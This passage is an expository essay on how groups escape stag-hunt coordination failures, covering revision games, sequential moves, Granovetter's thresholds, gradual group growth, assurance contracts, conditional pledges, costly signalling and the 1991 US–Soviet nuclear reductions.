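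That is a serious limitation, because in an ordinary stag hunt the safe action needs nobody's consent. Ben can walk off and catch a hare whether or not Ann makes a noise. If she can still change her equipment once he has gone, she loses only some time, but otherwise she is back in the original game. Kuhle's design is better suited to projects in which nobody can proceed alone, such as a joint announcement that needs both signatures, than to projects that people can quietly leave.

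### How much of this is really binding?

The hunters were supposed to have only words and acts they could take back, but in most of the designs above, there are a few they can't. In a revision game, any post may turn out to be final, because the player may not get another chance to revise it. Calcagno and colleagues use this feature to distinguish their model from cheap talk. The post on display at the deadline is a binding commitment in the strict sense, since the player can no longer change it.

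The table compares what becomes final in each design.

| Design | What players cannot undo | What is left if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Revision game | The post on display at the deadline | Messages that players can watch and change |
| Avoyan and Ramos's gradual commitment | Part of what they have announced | Non-binding talk, which did less well |
| Continuous cheap talk | Nothing | No change |
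| Kuhle's inspections | A veto by either player | The original stag hunt, with all its equilibria |

Someone or something has to make the last post count. A stock exchange does this by carrying out the orders. If a group has no such authority, the situation may do it, for example when a boat leaves at noon with whoever is on board. A deadline that the organiser merely announces doesn't do it if everyone can change their minds the next morning.

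In theory, though, even a small chance that the final posts will count is enough to make players post stag. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the posts take effect, and otherwise the hunters choose again, with both expecting everyone to hunt hare. If they choose again, Ann gets 3 whatever she posted. Her post therefore matters only if the posts take effect, and then it has the same consequences as before. So she still does better by posting stag if Ben is likely enough to follow.

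Hunters who both post stag may still hunt hare if they get to choose again. Their posts are little evidence of what either will do next, since Ann would have posted stag even if she planned to hunt hare the second time. The posts may still reassure people, as the experiments with ordinary talk suggest, but the theoretical guarantee covers only the one case in ten in which the posts take effect.

Jin and colleagues instead make hare the only choice that players can't undo. In the first of two periods, each player either takes hare for good or waits, which doesn't reduce their payoff. Those who wait learn whether anyone took hare, and then choose between stag and hare. A player who wants hare gains nothing by waiting, and waiting and then hunting hare regardless could only hurt someone who had read the delay as a sign of cooperation. If players care even slightly about others when doing so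 doesn't lower their own payoff, and expect the same of everyone else, waiting becomes a believable signal that a player will hunt stag.

This argument relies on players inferring a motive from a delay, and it doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which everybody waits and then hunts hare. But in Jin and colleagues' experiment with groups of four, the option to wait significantly increased efficient coordination, both in fixed groups and in groups that changed between rounds. Most players followed the predicted strategy of waiting and then cooperating if nobody had taken the safe option. The design suits cases where leaving is hard to reverse. Jin and colleagues' example is a bank run, where depositors who withdraw their money are unlikely to return it during the crisis.

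### Three ways to break the process

If all the players revise at the same moments, the argument from the deadline fails. Ann's post for stag encourages Ben only because it will probably still be there after he responds. When both can change at every turn, Ben has to guess what Ann will do at that same turn, which is the problem they started with. Calcagno and colleagues note that posting hare at every turn is then an equilibrium, however long the period lasts. An organiser who has people fill in a new form together every Friday unintentionally creates this problem. Calling on them one at a time, in random order, would avoid it.

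Last-minute switching has a similar effect. If both hunters have posted stag but each can secretly switch in the final second, that second is an ordinary stag hunt without communication, apart from any reassurance the earlier posts gave. Random turns prevent this because nobody can count on making the last change. In financial markets, the time it takes to withdraw an order also prevents it. An organiser should be wary of software that lets everyone make instant changes up to the deadline.

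Revising posts is pointless if players can't see each other's, and players who see only some still have to guess about the rest. If the hunt needs all ten hunters, one who can see that two others have posted stag still needs to be about 93 per cent sure of each of the other seven, assuming they act independently, which is barely less than the 94.5 per cent she would need if she saw nobody's post. Even a hunter who can see all nine other posts may hesitate if the others can see only two each, because she has to judge whether they know enough to stay with stag.

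Unequal visibility may be a particular problem because it can keep a population split between two actions, as in the model by Arigapudi and colleagues. They suggest that people with little information often fail to look for more because they wrongly assume that a handful of cases represents the whole. Their model has no deadline and no posts, so it applies to revision games only by analogy. If the analogy holds, an organiser should show every post to everyone, instead of giving a few coordinators a full view and expecting the rest to ask their neighbours.

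### A compulsory period for second thoughts

A proposal nicknamed "boomerang" uses revocable announcements for a different purpose. It is meant for situations like chicken, where both sides may rush to commit first and end up committed to a collision. Players could withdraw any commitment during a fixed period. Before the period ended, each player would submit a sealed final decision, and the player who had committed second could make his decision depend on the first player's. In chicken, the second driver could then promise to swerve unless the first withdrew his commitment.

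The proposal still relies on a binding final step, so it needs a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records who committed first and enforces the final decisions. That system would also have to stop people from making faster commitments elsewhere. A compulsory delay would help little in most stag hunts, because the danger is usually that people hold back, not that they commit too hastily. It could help when there are several stags, because a group would have time to notice that its members had committed to different ones.

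## Starting small and choosing who moves first

When a hunter walks to her post in plain view and is too far away to get back in time for a hare, her partners no longer have to guess what she will do. Her move is more reliable evidence than a message or a post she can still change.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have the payoffs of the running example, and the hunt needs all three. They choose in that order, each seeing the earlier choices, and nobody can change a choice afterwards. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which starts with the last player and works back to the first.

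- **Cara** chooses last. If Ann and Ben have both chosen stag, she gets 5 from stag and 3 from hare, so she chooses stag. If either has chosen hare, so does she.
- **Ben** chooses after Ann. If she has chosen stag, he can work out that Cara will join them if he does, so stag gives him 5 and hare 3.
- **Ann** can work out both of their replies, so she also expects 5 from stag and chooses it.

The same reasoning works for any number of hunters. Ben or Cara may be confused or distracted, so Ann still has to think each of them about 77.5 per cent reliable, the same figure as when all three choose at once. But she now has to judge only whether they will take 5 rather than 3 when they can get it, which is much easier than guessing what they believe about one another. Ben has to be 60 per cent sure of Cara, and Cara doesn't have to trust anyone. An organiser should therefore ask the people who would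 be hurt least by a loss, or who know the others best, to go first, and leave the most nervous until last.

The argument fails if all three can change their minds together after Cara has chosen, for the same reason that last-second switching spoils a revision game.

Poor visibility can also undo the benefit of having one player move first, as it did with the inspections in Kuhle's model. If Ben doubts from the start that Ann will hunt stag and watches her through a mist, he may glimpse her at the stag post, assume he is mistaken, and hunt hare. Ann can foresee this, so she has no reason to go to the post. In clear weather, seeing her there would have removed his doubt.

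### Firms that will follow but not lead

Hunters can take turns only if someone sets the order. Firms choosing a technical standard decide for themselves when to move, and may not know which others want to switch. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) asked whether an industry can get stuck with an old standard when a better one is available. They found that it can't if the firms have identical preferences and all know it, because each can work out that the others will follow. But if each firm knows only its own preferences, the industry can stay with the old standard even though every firm would gain if they all switched, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.

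In one bandwagon model, two firms each have two chances to switch and cannot switch back. A very keen firm switches at the first chance, and a firm that strongly prefers the old standard never does. A firm in between waits, and switches at the second chance only if the other has already switched. Two firms of this kind will wait for each other and never switch.

A made-up example shows how often this can happen. Suppose a firm's gain from a joint switch is equally likely to be anything between −5 and 5. A firm that switches alone loses 3, and one that keeps the old standard gets 0. A firm that leads has an even chance that the other will join it, so if its own gain is *v*, it expects *v*/2 − 3/2. If it waits, it gains *v* only when the other firm leads, which has a probability of (5 − *c*)/10 if firms lead only when their gain is above a cut-off *c*. At the cut-off, leading and waiting must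 be equally good, so *c*² = 15 and *c* is about 3.87.

When both firms would gain from switching, there is a 60 per cent chance that neither will lead. A firm with a gain between 3 and 3.87 would profit on average by leading, but it does better by waiting to see whether the other firm leads.

The firms can solve this problem by each announcing first whether it would like to switch. Two firms that would both gain can then find this out and switch together. In this example, a firm that would lose by switching gains nothing by pretending it wants to switch.

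Talk can do harm when the firms disagree. Suppose one firm would gain 5 from a joint switch and the other would lose 1, but a firm that stayed behind on the old standard would lose 2. If the keen firm led, the reluctant one would follow to limit its losses, and the two would be better off by 4 in total. If they talk first, the reluctant firm has a reason to say it will never switch. The keen firm cannot tell whether the other would really refuse to follow, so it may not risk leading. Farrell and Saloner found that communication removes the inertia between firms that agree but can worsen it between firms that don't. Polling people before a launch is therefore useful when an organiser expects near-unanimous support, but it may stop a change that many would follow grudgingly but never vote for.

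### What waiting does in experiments

The option to wait held Farrell and Saloner's firms back but helped the players in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, because a different choice was final in each case. The firms could not undo a switch to the new standard, while the players could not undo an early choice of hare.

Players earned 55 points each if all four members of a group hunted stag. Hunting hare always earned 45, and a stag hunter whose group fell short got 5. To expect more from stag than from hare, a player therefore had to be more than 80 per cent sure that all three others would hunt stag, or about 93 per cent sure of each. When everyone in a fixed group chose at once, only 14 per cent of groups reached the good outcome. With the option to wait, the rate averaged more than 60 per cent over 15 rounds. Earnings were 49.6 points a round with that option and 42.4 without it, which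 is less than the 45 that everyone would have earned by hunting hare.

Jin and colleagues also tried making the choice of stag irreversible. Each player could commit to stag in the first of two periods or wait, and those who waited then chose between stag and hare. This should work with two players, because the one who waited can complete the hunt. With four, the players who waited still face a stag hunt among themselves. The most common plan was to wait and then hunt stag only if all three others had already committed to it. If everyone does this, nobody hunts stag. The design did not significantly improve on simultaneous choice. Ann, Ben and Cara don't have this problem because they have as many turns as hunters, so each needs to consider only the hunters who come after.

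Waiting to hunt stag is less safe among strangers. When players changed groups every round, the option to wait raised full cooperation by about 17 percentage points, from almost zero. But average earnings were 43.7 points, less than the 45 everyone would have earned by taking hare. More players hunted stag in groups where someone else waited and then took hare.

In the fixed groups, about 10 per cent of choices were to wait and then hunt hare whatever happened. If such players were spread evenly, someone who saw the whole group wait would have only about a 70 per cent chance that all three others would hunt stag, which is less than she needs. Fixed groups presumably do better because these players spoil the hunt for the same few partners each time, while everyone else keeps partners who have reliably hunted stag after waiting.

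### Whom to recruit first

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies people who decide whether to join in by looking at how many others already have. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of the group that has to join before that person will. In a riot, for example, instigators have a threshold of zero, while respectable citizens may wait until 80 or 90 per cent of the crowd has joined. This threshold counts people who have visibly acted, whereas the belief threshold measures confidence in people who haven't yet acted.

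Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 joins even if nobody else has. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still join, but nobody would be willing to be second, so only one person would take part.

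The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. In a survey of attitudes, the two groups would look almost identical, and an observer who saw one person protesting alone would probably conclude, wrongly, that the others didn't care. The position of the gap also matters. If the person with a threshold of 50 had moved to 51 instead, half of the group would still join.

An organiser can look for gaps by listing people in order of their thresholds. Joining stops at the first person who needs to see more people than there are ahead of him on the list. In the stalled group of 100, any one extra recruit would restart the process. Even the person with a threshold of 99 would bring the total to two, so both people with a threshold of 2 would join and the rest would follow. But it is much easier to persuade someone with a threshold of 2 to join after seeing one person. The organiser should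 therefore spend the most effort on the people just beyond the gap, because the most enthusiastic supporters will join anyway and the most respected sceptics are hard to win over.

Sometimes everyone has the same threshold. In the earlier project, each member gets half the number who join, and staying out pays 3. A newcomer therefore gains at once only if six of the ten have already joined. If only five have, the sixth gets exactly 3, the same as by staying out. The organiser needs six people who will accept a temporary loss, and the other four will then join without persuasion.

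People who look ahead don't need as much help. In the stalled group, a person with a threshold of 2 could join second if she knew that the others would follow and that she would then gain. Telling hesitant people who is likely to join after them may therefore work as well as finding another recruit.

People also act on impulse, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes Granovetter's cascades less sensitive to such gaps. If each of the 99 people who hold back has a 1 per cent chance each day of joining for no particular reason, and stays once in, there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody will fill the gap on the first day. Macy and Evtushenko also examined how a collective action can succeed when a group has little interest in it, so people who have joined did not necessarily want to.

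### Growing the group slowly

Small groups coordinate more easily, so an organiser can start with one and add people later. Weber (2006) tested this in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, using the weakest-link game. When van Huyck and colleagues ran this game, pairs usually succeeded but large groups always failed. In Weber's version, each player earned 90 cents a round if everyone chose the top effort of 7, and 30 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents.

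Five groups had 12 members from the start. The other groups began as pairs and grew to 12 over 22 rounds, almost always by one person at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine of these groups, newcomers had seen the group's lowest effort in every earlier round, and the existing members knew this. In three others, newcomers waited in another room and saw nothing. The table shows the lowest effort in each group in its fourth round with 12 members.

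| How the group reached 12 members | Lowest effort in each group |
|---|---|
| All 12 from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grown, newcomers saw the record | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grown, newcomers did not see it | 1, 1, 1 |

The one large group that was still at 4 later fell to 1 as well. Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers kept their lowest effort at 7 as they grew from two members to 12, which no large group had managed in earlier experiments without communication. But another three had fallen to 1 by the time the twelfth member joined. When Weber counts each group as a single observation, the advantage over groups that started large is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so the experiment shows that growth can work but doesn't establish how reliably.

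The record seems to have been essential. In the groups where newcomers could not see it, effort had dropped to the minimum by the time there were eight members. At least six of the ten newcomers in each of these groups chose less than 7 on their first turn, so the drop was not due to a single bad recruit. The existing members also knew that the newcomers were uninformed, which gave them a reason to be cautious. An organiser should therefore show newcomers the group's record and make sure the existing members know they have seen it.

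In grown groups, most falls in the lowest effort (24 of 34) happened when somebody joined. One group came to expect its lowest effort to fall by one whenever it grew, and its members began lowering their own effort in advance.

In a separate experiment, Weber let one participant in each of four groups act as manager and decide how fast the group should expand. All four expanded too quickly at first, and effort fell. Two started again more slowly and finished with 12 members and a lowest effort of 6 or 7. Weber suggests that a manager might do better to add people only once the group meets certain conditions, instead of on a fixed timetable. For example, the manager could wait for several rounds of full effort after each new arrival.

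Groups can also manage their own growth. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let players leave and merge groups in a weakest-link game where larger groups could earn more. Large, efficient groups prevailed in most of the communities they studied. Small founding groups seemed to establish a norm of full effort and trust that nobody would panic at an occasional dip. People who had doubted at first eventually joined in. Weber's declining groups may have lacked this trust, since their members treated each dip as the start of a trend.

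### Raising the stakes

An organiser who needs the whole group to take part from the beginning can start with a smaller task. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of lenders who make small loans to a group of borrowers and offer larger ones after every member has repaid. Another of its examples is the 1997 anti-bribery convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which needed every country's effort because corrupt business could move to the laxest country. Countries reached it in steps after attempts at an immediate treaty had failed.

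In one experiment, each player could contribute a set amount or nothing, and contributors got a return only if everyone in the group contributed. All groups faced the same high stake in the last six of 12 periods, but their first six periods differed.

| Stake in the first six periods | Groups in which everyone contributed in the last period |
|---|---|
| High from the start | 16.7% |
| Low throughout, followed by a jump | 33.3% |
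| Raised a little each period | 61.1% |

When the stakes are lower, players lose less from a mistake, so they can find out what the others are like at less risk. Lower stakes do not by themselves make stag a better bet. If every payoff in the running example shrinks to a tenth, the belief threshold is still 0.6.

Suppose Ann thinks there is an even chance that Ben is reliable. In a full hunt, stag would give her an average of 2.5, so she would choose hare and get 3. If they first hold a trial for a tenth of the stakes, hunting stag in the trial gives her an average of only 0.05 less than hunting hare. If an unreliable Ben would not hunt stag even in the trial, she learns from it whether he is reliable. In the full hunt, she can then choose stag if he is and hare if he isn't, for an average of 4.

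She learns nothing from the trial if an unreliable Ben would also turn up when so little was at stake. If only some unreliable partners would, his turning up partly reassures her, like a promise that some hare hunters would also make. This may explain why the jump worked less well than the gradual rise. Six successes at a low stake show that the others will cooperate when little is at stake, but not what they will do when the stake is high. Each stage has to be hard enough that someone who would fail at the next one might already fail at this one.

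Ye and colleagues also tested whether the effect carried over to new partners by reshuffling players from all three treatments into new groups at the same high stake. Players whose stakes had risen gradually were at first 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute, but they became less willing once they found that their new partners did not always contribute. In a further experiment, the researchers asked players how likely they thought the others were to contribute, and these beliefs rose and fell with the group's results. The gradual rise apparently made players more confident that others would contribute, but only while their experience supported that belief.

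A sudden change sometimes works better than a gradual one. Ye and colleagues discuss an experiment by Offerman and van der Veen on subsidies for a public good after cooperation had failed. A large subsidy raised contributions more when it came all at once than when it rose in steps. A group that expects cooperation to fail may need a change large enough that its members can't overlook it.

### Projects that pay nothing until they are finished

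Each period in Ye and colleagues' experiment was a separate project with its own reward. A half-built bridge is of no use, so its builders can divide the work into stages but not the reward. In 1991, the economists Anat Admati and Motty Perry modelled this kind of project with two partners who take turns to contribute. The partners cannot recover past contributions or commit to future ones. They receive the reward only when the project is complete, and delay reduces its value.

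A partner who contributes a large share early gains no leverage over the other, who will consider only how much remains. So each contributes just enough that the other would rather continue than wait.

Suppose a finished project is worth 10 to each partner and costs 6 in total, and each turn of delay reduces the value of anything still to come by 10 per cent. In a simplified version of the model, where each unit contributed costs its giver one unit, we can again work out the steps by going backwards from the end.

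1. When 1 or less remains, the partner whose turn it is will finish the job. Leaving it to the other would save at most 1 but reduce the benefit from 10 to 9.
2. When more remains, the partner will pay to bring it down to 1 and let the other finish. This gives 9 minus the payment. Waiting for the other to make this payment, and then finishing the job two turns from now, is worth 0.81 × (10 − 1), or 7.29. So the partner will pay at most 1.71.
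3. The same comparison gives a maximum of 1.39 for the step before that and 1.12 for the one before that.

The partners therefore contribute 0.78, 1.12, 1.39, 1.71 and 1.00. The contributions start small and grow until the last one, even though neither partner is testing the other's character.

The maximum payment is smaller for each step further from completion, and the steps can't total more than 10. In this version, the partners therefore finish only projects that either would have paid for alone, although any project costing less than 20 would benefit them as a pair. Admati and Perry assume that large contributions are disproportionately expensive, which gives the partners another reason to take small steps. They also find that some worthwhile projects never get finished. Small contributions limit what each partner can lose, but they don't guarantee that anyone will make the first one.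 If an organiser can redesign the project so that its early parts are useful on their own, such as a footbridge before a road bridge, people have a reason to start even if they doubt that the rest will follow.

### Making it pay to go early

Some projects are hard to redesign this way. The protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is vulnerable to mistakes and attacks, but a network that installs a secure version alone bears the cost without becoming safer. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, argues that engineers have focused too much on technical solutions to a coordination failure. They try to make new technology "incrementally deployable", meaning that early adopters benefit from it (Avramopoulos, 2018, *On incremental deployability*). Avramopoulos thinks that software and hardware alone can rarely achieve this for fundamental changes,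 and proposes two social mechanisms to help.

One mechanism is an election that relies on enforceable voluntary commitments. In a simple version, each hunter votes on whether to hunt stag, and the votes bind everyone only if all are in favour. Voting yes can't commit a hunter to hunting stag without the others, so no hunter has a reason to vote no. Avramopoulos stresses that being able to commit can be enough to bring about the good outcome, even if nobody has to commit to a particular action. But a group with no one to enforce the commitments cannot use this mechanism.

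The other is insurance, in which an outsider promises to compensate anyone who cooperates and is let down. In the running example, promising 3.5 to a stag hunter whose partner hunts hare makes stag better than hare whatever the partner does. Both then hunt stag, and the insurer pays nothing. If a hunt needs all ten hunters, the insurer has to cover nine of them, and the tenth will join once she knows the others are covered. If the payoff from joining is instead half the number who join, covering six is enough.

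Insurance also needs a binding promise, but only from the insurer. The hunters have to trust that the insurer can pay, since one absence from a hunt that needs all ten could produce nine claims at once. The insurer has to check that claimants hunted stag. A hunter who secretly caught a hare and then claimed for a failed stag hunt would collect 6.5, more than they would have got from the stag.

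## Conditional pledges and costly first moves

Insurance removes the risk of hunting stag, but it needs an outsider who can pay. A group without one can try a conditional pledge, in which each member says "I will if enough others will", so that no one agrees to hunt stag alone.

When somebody enforces the pledges, the arrangement is called an assurance contract. Each person pledges to contribute, and a third party collects the contributions only if enough people have pledged by a deadline. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way.

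Suppose ten hunters with the payoffs of the running example are offered a contract to hunt stag together, and the hunt needs all ten. If anyone refuses to sign, the contract releases the others in time to catch a hare, so each gets 3. If all ten sign, each gets 5. Signing never leaves a hunter worse off than refusing, whatever the others do. Avramopoulos's election is a contract of this kind.

A hunter who expects somebody else to refuse may still not bother to sign, because her signature would change nothing. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 that the organiser pay a small bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. With a bonus of 0.1, a hunter who signs gets 3.1 instead of 3 if someone else refuses, and 5 instead of 3 if everyone else signs. Signing is then better in both cases, and if everyone signs, the organiser pays no bonus.

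### Keeping a pledge that nobody enforces

Now suppose there is no third party. Each of the ten hunters tells the group, "I will hunt stag if the other nine have said this too." If Ann is sure that the others will come, she expects to get 5 by keeping her pledge and 3 by breaking it, so she keeps it for her own benefit, as does everyone else.

The same pledge achieves nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is sure that the other will cooperate still gains by breaking her word. An enforced contract would work in both games, but a group with no enforcer has to know which game it is playing.

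Even in a stag hunt, ten people can all pledge to hunt stag and still not do it. Anyone who suspects that the others won't keep their pledges should hunt hare, so everyone hunting hare remains an equilibrium. Like any promise, the pledges work only by raising people's confidence in each other. But a cautious person can make a conditional pledge honestly. Someone who would hunt hare if she lost faith in the others can't truthfully say "I will hunt stag", but she can say that she will if nine others pledge the same. Everybody can then see from the count how many people are willing. Aumann's objection still applies, though, if a hare hunter gains when the others hunt stag.

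Conditional pledges can also work when a group would stall if people joined one at a time. In Granovetter's stalled group of 100, one person was willing to start but nobody was willing to be second. Suppose each person writes on a slip how many others he needs, and will accept a pledge in place of seeing someone join. Nobody needs more than 99 others, so everyone's condition is met if all 100 take part. An organiser who collects the slips can announce this, and everyone can then join together.

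### Writing the condition

The condition in a pledge should count only people whose participation affects the result. Ten pledges are not much use if three come from people who don't know how to hunt.

Choosing how many pledges to require is harder. If each of ten people is 95 per cent likely to pledge, all ten will do so only 60 per cent of the time, but at least nine will do so 91 per cent of the time. Requiring all ten pledges when the hunt doesn't need everyone therefore makes it much more likely that the hunt never starts. But extra pledges protect the group against people who don't turn up. Suppose any eight hunters can bring down the stag. Each hunter needs the others to be about 93 per cent reliable if the group sets out with exactly eight pledges, but only 75 per cent reliable if it waits for ten.

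Somebody also has to check how many people have pledged, and a public list is the simplest way to do it. A condition such as "if enough people seem serious" leaves each hunter to judge for herself, so Ann may think it has been met when Ben doesn't. Checking whether people have kept their pledges is often harder, especially if they act in private. If nobody can find out until the hunt is over, the group can rely on the pledges only as far as it trusts the people who made them.

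Pledges should also expire. A pledge made in spring is poor evidence of what someone will do in autumn, because they may have moved away or lost interest. A deadline lets people go back to hunting hare if too few have pledged, and asking people to renew their pledges gives the group an up-to-date count.

Conditional pledges fail when each person waits for another to act. If Ann says "I will go once you have gone" and Ben says the same, both can be sincere, but neither will go. This held back the players whom Jin and colleagues allowed to commit irreversibly to stag. The solution is to make each pledge depend on other people's pledges, which they can give without risk, and to set a time for everyone to act together.

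A player can also set a condition that she expects never to be met. If she wants credit for goodwill, she can promise to cooperate as soon as a particular rival does, knowing that the rival has already refused. Pledges by AI companies to show restraint if their competitors do can raise the same suspicion. It helps to ask such a player what smaller number of cooperating players would be enough, and what she is doing to reach that number.

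### Paying in instalments

Raemon's *Iterated Trust Kickstarters* describes a way to build up pledges without an enforcer, using an example from Schelling. Alice and Bob can each put $1 million into a venture. If both pay, each gets the million back plus a $500,000 profit. If only one pays, the other can run off with the money. Stealing $1 million is better than earning $500,000, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

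In Raemon's solution, each partner pays $10, checks that the other has paid, and then pays another $10. Anyone who cheats gains $10 but gives up $500,000, so the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Suppose, as in Skyrms's repeated game, that each partner either keeps paying until the other cheats or cheats at the first instalment. The belief threshold is then the size of an instalment divided by $500,000.

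| Instalments | Size of each | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500,000 | 1 |
| 4 | $250,000 | 0.5 |
| 10 | $100,000 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | $10 | 0.00002 |

With two instalments, a partner gains as much by stealing the first as by finishing the venture. With ten, the threshold is down to 0.2, and 100,000 would take up a lot of the partners' time. Raemon suspects this is why contractors ask for half their fee in advance rather than a long series of small payments.

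The calculation assumes that nobody can steal the earlier instalments, perhaps because the partners have already spent them on the venture. If the money instead builds up in an account that either partner can empty, one who waits until the end can take the other's whole million, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

Raemon applies the same idea to trust. Joe misses deadlines, and his manager Henry shouts at him and checks everything he does. In a trust kickstarter, each offers to change if the other does. Neither can change his habits overnight, so Raemon suggests that they extend a little trust at a time, allow for some lapses, and agree on how to say that it isn't working. Raemon had never carried a trust kickstarter through to the end. The experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which gradually rising stakes did better than a sudden jump, gives some indirect support to building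 trust gradually.

A reader of the post objected that people often want a specific apology, and that the wrong one, such as "I'm sorry you feel that way", can be insulting. Each side may then think it has done its half and the other hasn't. The pledge should therefore spell out what each person will do.

### When the other player may not want the stag

All of this assumes that the players would cooperate if they trusted one another. But Ann may suspect that Ben would rather exploit her. She then can't tell from his pledge whether his payoffs are those of a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because he would make the pledge either way.

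A player might learn more from her partner's actions than from his pledges. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) studied costly signals between states that mistrust each other. It found that two trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. A first move is persuasive when an untrustworthy player would lose too much by imitating it.

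The amount of reassurance follows from arithmetic. Suppose Ann's trust in Ben, the probability she gives to his being trustworthy, is 0.5. Every trustworthy player would make a certain conciliatory move, and so would one third of the others. Out of 60 people like Ben, the move would be made by all 30 who are trustworthy and ten who aren't, or 40 in total. When Ann sees Ben make the move, her trust therefore rises to 30/40, or 0.75. If trustworthy players will hunt stag and the others won't, this takes her past the threshold of 0.6 in the running example.

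If two thirds of the untrustworthy players would imitate the move, Ann's trust would rise only to 0.6, which is not enough to make stag better than hare. When her initial trust is lower, the share of imitators must be smaller. If she starts at 0.2, the move makes stag better than hare only if fewer than a sixth of untrustworthy players would make it.

### How large the first move should be

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a version of Kydd's model with these payoffs.

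| | Both cooperate | Defects on a cooperator | Both defect | Cooperates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy player | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Untrustworthy player | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Two players meet twice. The second meeting has the payoffs in the table. Suppose the first has 0.8 times those payoffs, and each player thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is trustworthy. We can check whether trustworthy players will cooperate at the first meeting while untrustworthy ones defect.

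- **An untrustworthy player** who defects at once has a one in three chance of exploiting a cooperator, for an average of 0.53. He gets nothing later, because the other now knows what he is. If he pretends to be trustworthy, he loses 0.27 on average at the first meeting and gains 0.67 at the second, for a total of 0.40. So he defects at once.
- **A trustworthy player** who cooperates breaks even on average at the first meeting and gets 0.67 at the second. If she defects, she gets 0.27 at the first and nothing at the second. So she cooperates.

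With trust at one third, cooperating in the first meeting shows that a player is trustworthy if that meeting is worth between two thirds and 2 times as much as the second. If it is worth only 0.4 times as much, an untrustworthy player gets 0.27 by defecting at once and 0.53 by pretending to be trustworthy, so he pretends, and cooperating no longer distinguishes the two types of player. If it is worth more than twice as much, a trustworthy player is afraid to cooperate.

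This range narrows as trust falls, to between 0.2 and 0.25 at a trust of 0.1, but it never closes completely. Kydd therefore argued that trustworthy states can always find a way to reassure each other, however little they trust each other at first. His critics, the offensive realists, think states can almost never be confident of one another's intentions. They say a cooperative move will be either too dangerous for a well-meaning state to make or too minor to prove anything. In the model they are wrong, but when trust is low the players have very little room for error, and someone has to choose the size of the first move without knowing exactly how much trust there is.

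Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, most of them undergraduates. The computer gave each player one of the two sets of payoffs, scaled to pay up to $1 at the second meeting, and told them how likely the other player was to be trustworthy. The stakes of the first meeting ranged from 0.2 times to twice those of the second. Of the players who cooperated in the first meeting, fewer than 60 per cent were trustworthy when its stakes were lowest, compared with almost 85 per cent when they were highest. But trustworthy players cooperated less often at the highest stakes. As the model predicts, pairs of trustworthy players did best when the first meeting had intermediate stakes.

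The model predicts that two trustworthy players will always cooperate at the second meeting in 14 of the 18 conditions tested, but they still did so much less often. With all levels of trust combined, their best rate was just over 40 per cent. Even when each had a two in three chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, the best rate was 54 per cent. At the lowest level of trust, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

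Excessive pessimism seems to explain part of this. Where trustworthy players had good reason to cooperate at the first meeting, those who defected raised their trust less after seeing the other player cooperate than those who cooperated did. They also guessed the other player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. In one high-trust condition, cooperating first earned an average of $0.91, while defecting earned $0.65. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that diplomats may reason better than students. Even so, a first mover can expect a well-judged gesture to persuade fewer people than theory predicts.

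### The nuclear reductions of 1991

The idea of reducing hostility through a series of first moves goes back to the psychologist Charles Osgood, who in 1962 proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces small conciliatory steps, carries them out on schedule whether or not the other has promised anything, and invites the other to respond in kind. It keeps enough weapons to defend itself, and takes larger steps if the other side reciprocates.

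The best-known exchange of this kind took place at the end of the Cold War. In August 1991, a failed coup in Moscow raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On 27 September, US President George H. W. Bush announced a long list of nuclear reductions on television. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps, but said he would carry out his own regardless. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with his own list on 5 October. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) describes both lists, and the table gives the main items. Tactical nuclear weapons are those meant for use on or near a battlefield.

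| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, warheads for tactical missiles, and mines |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove from surface ships and attack submarines, and destroy many | Remove from surface ships and multipurpose submarines, and destroy some |
| Air-defence warheads | – | Move to central storage, and destroy some |
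| Long-range forces | Take all strategic bombers off alert, along with missiles due for retirement | Take heavy bombers and 503 missiles off alert |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missile programmes and a short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |

Bush announced further cuts in January 1992. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, answered the next day by promising to destroy a third of Russia's sea-based tactical weapons, half of its air-defence warheads and half of its tactical weapons for aircraft.

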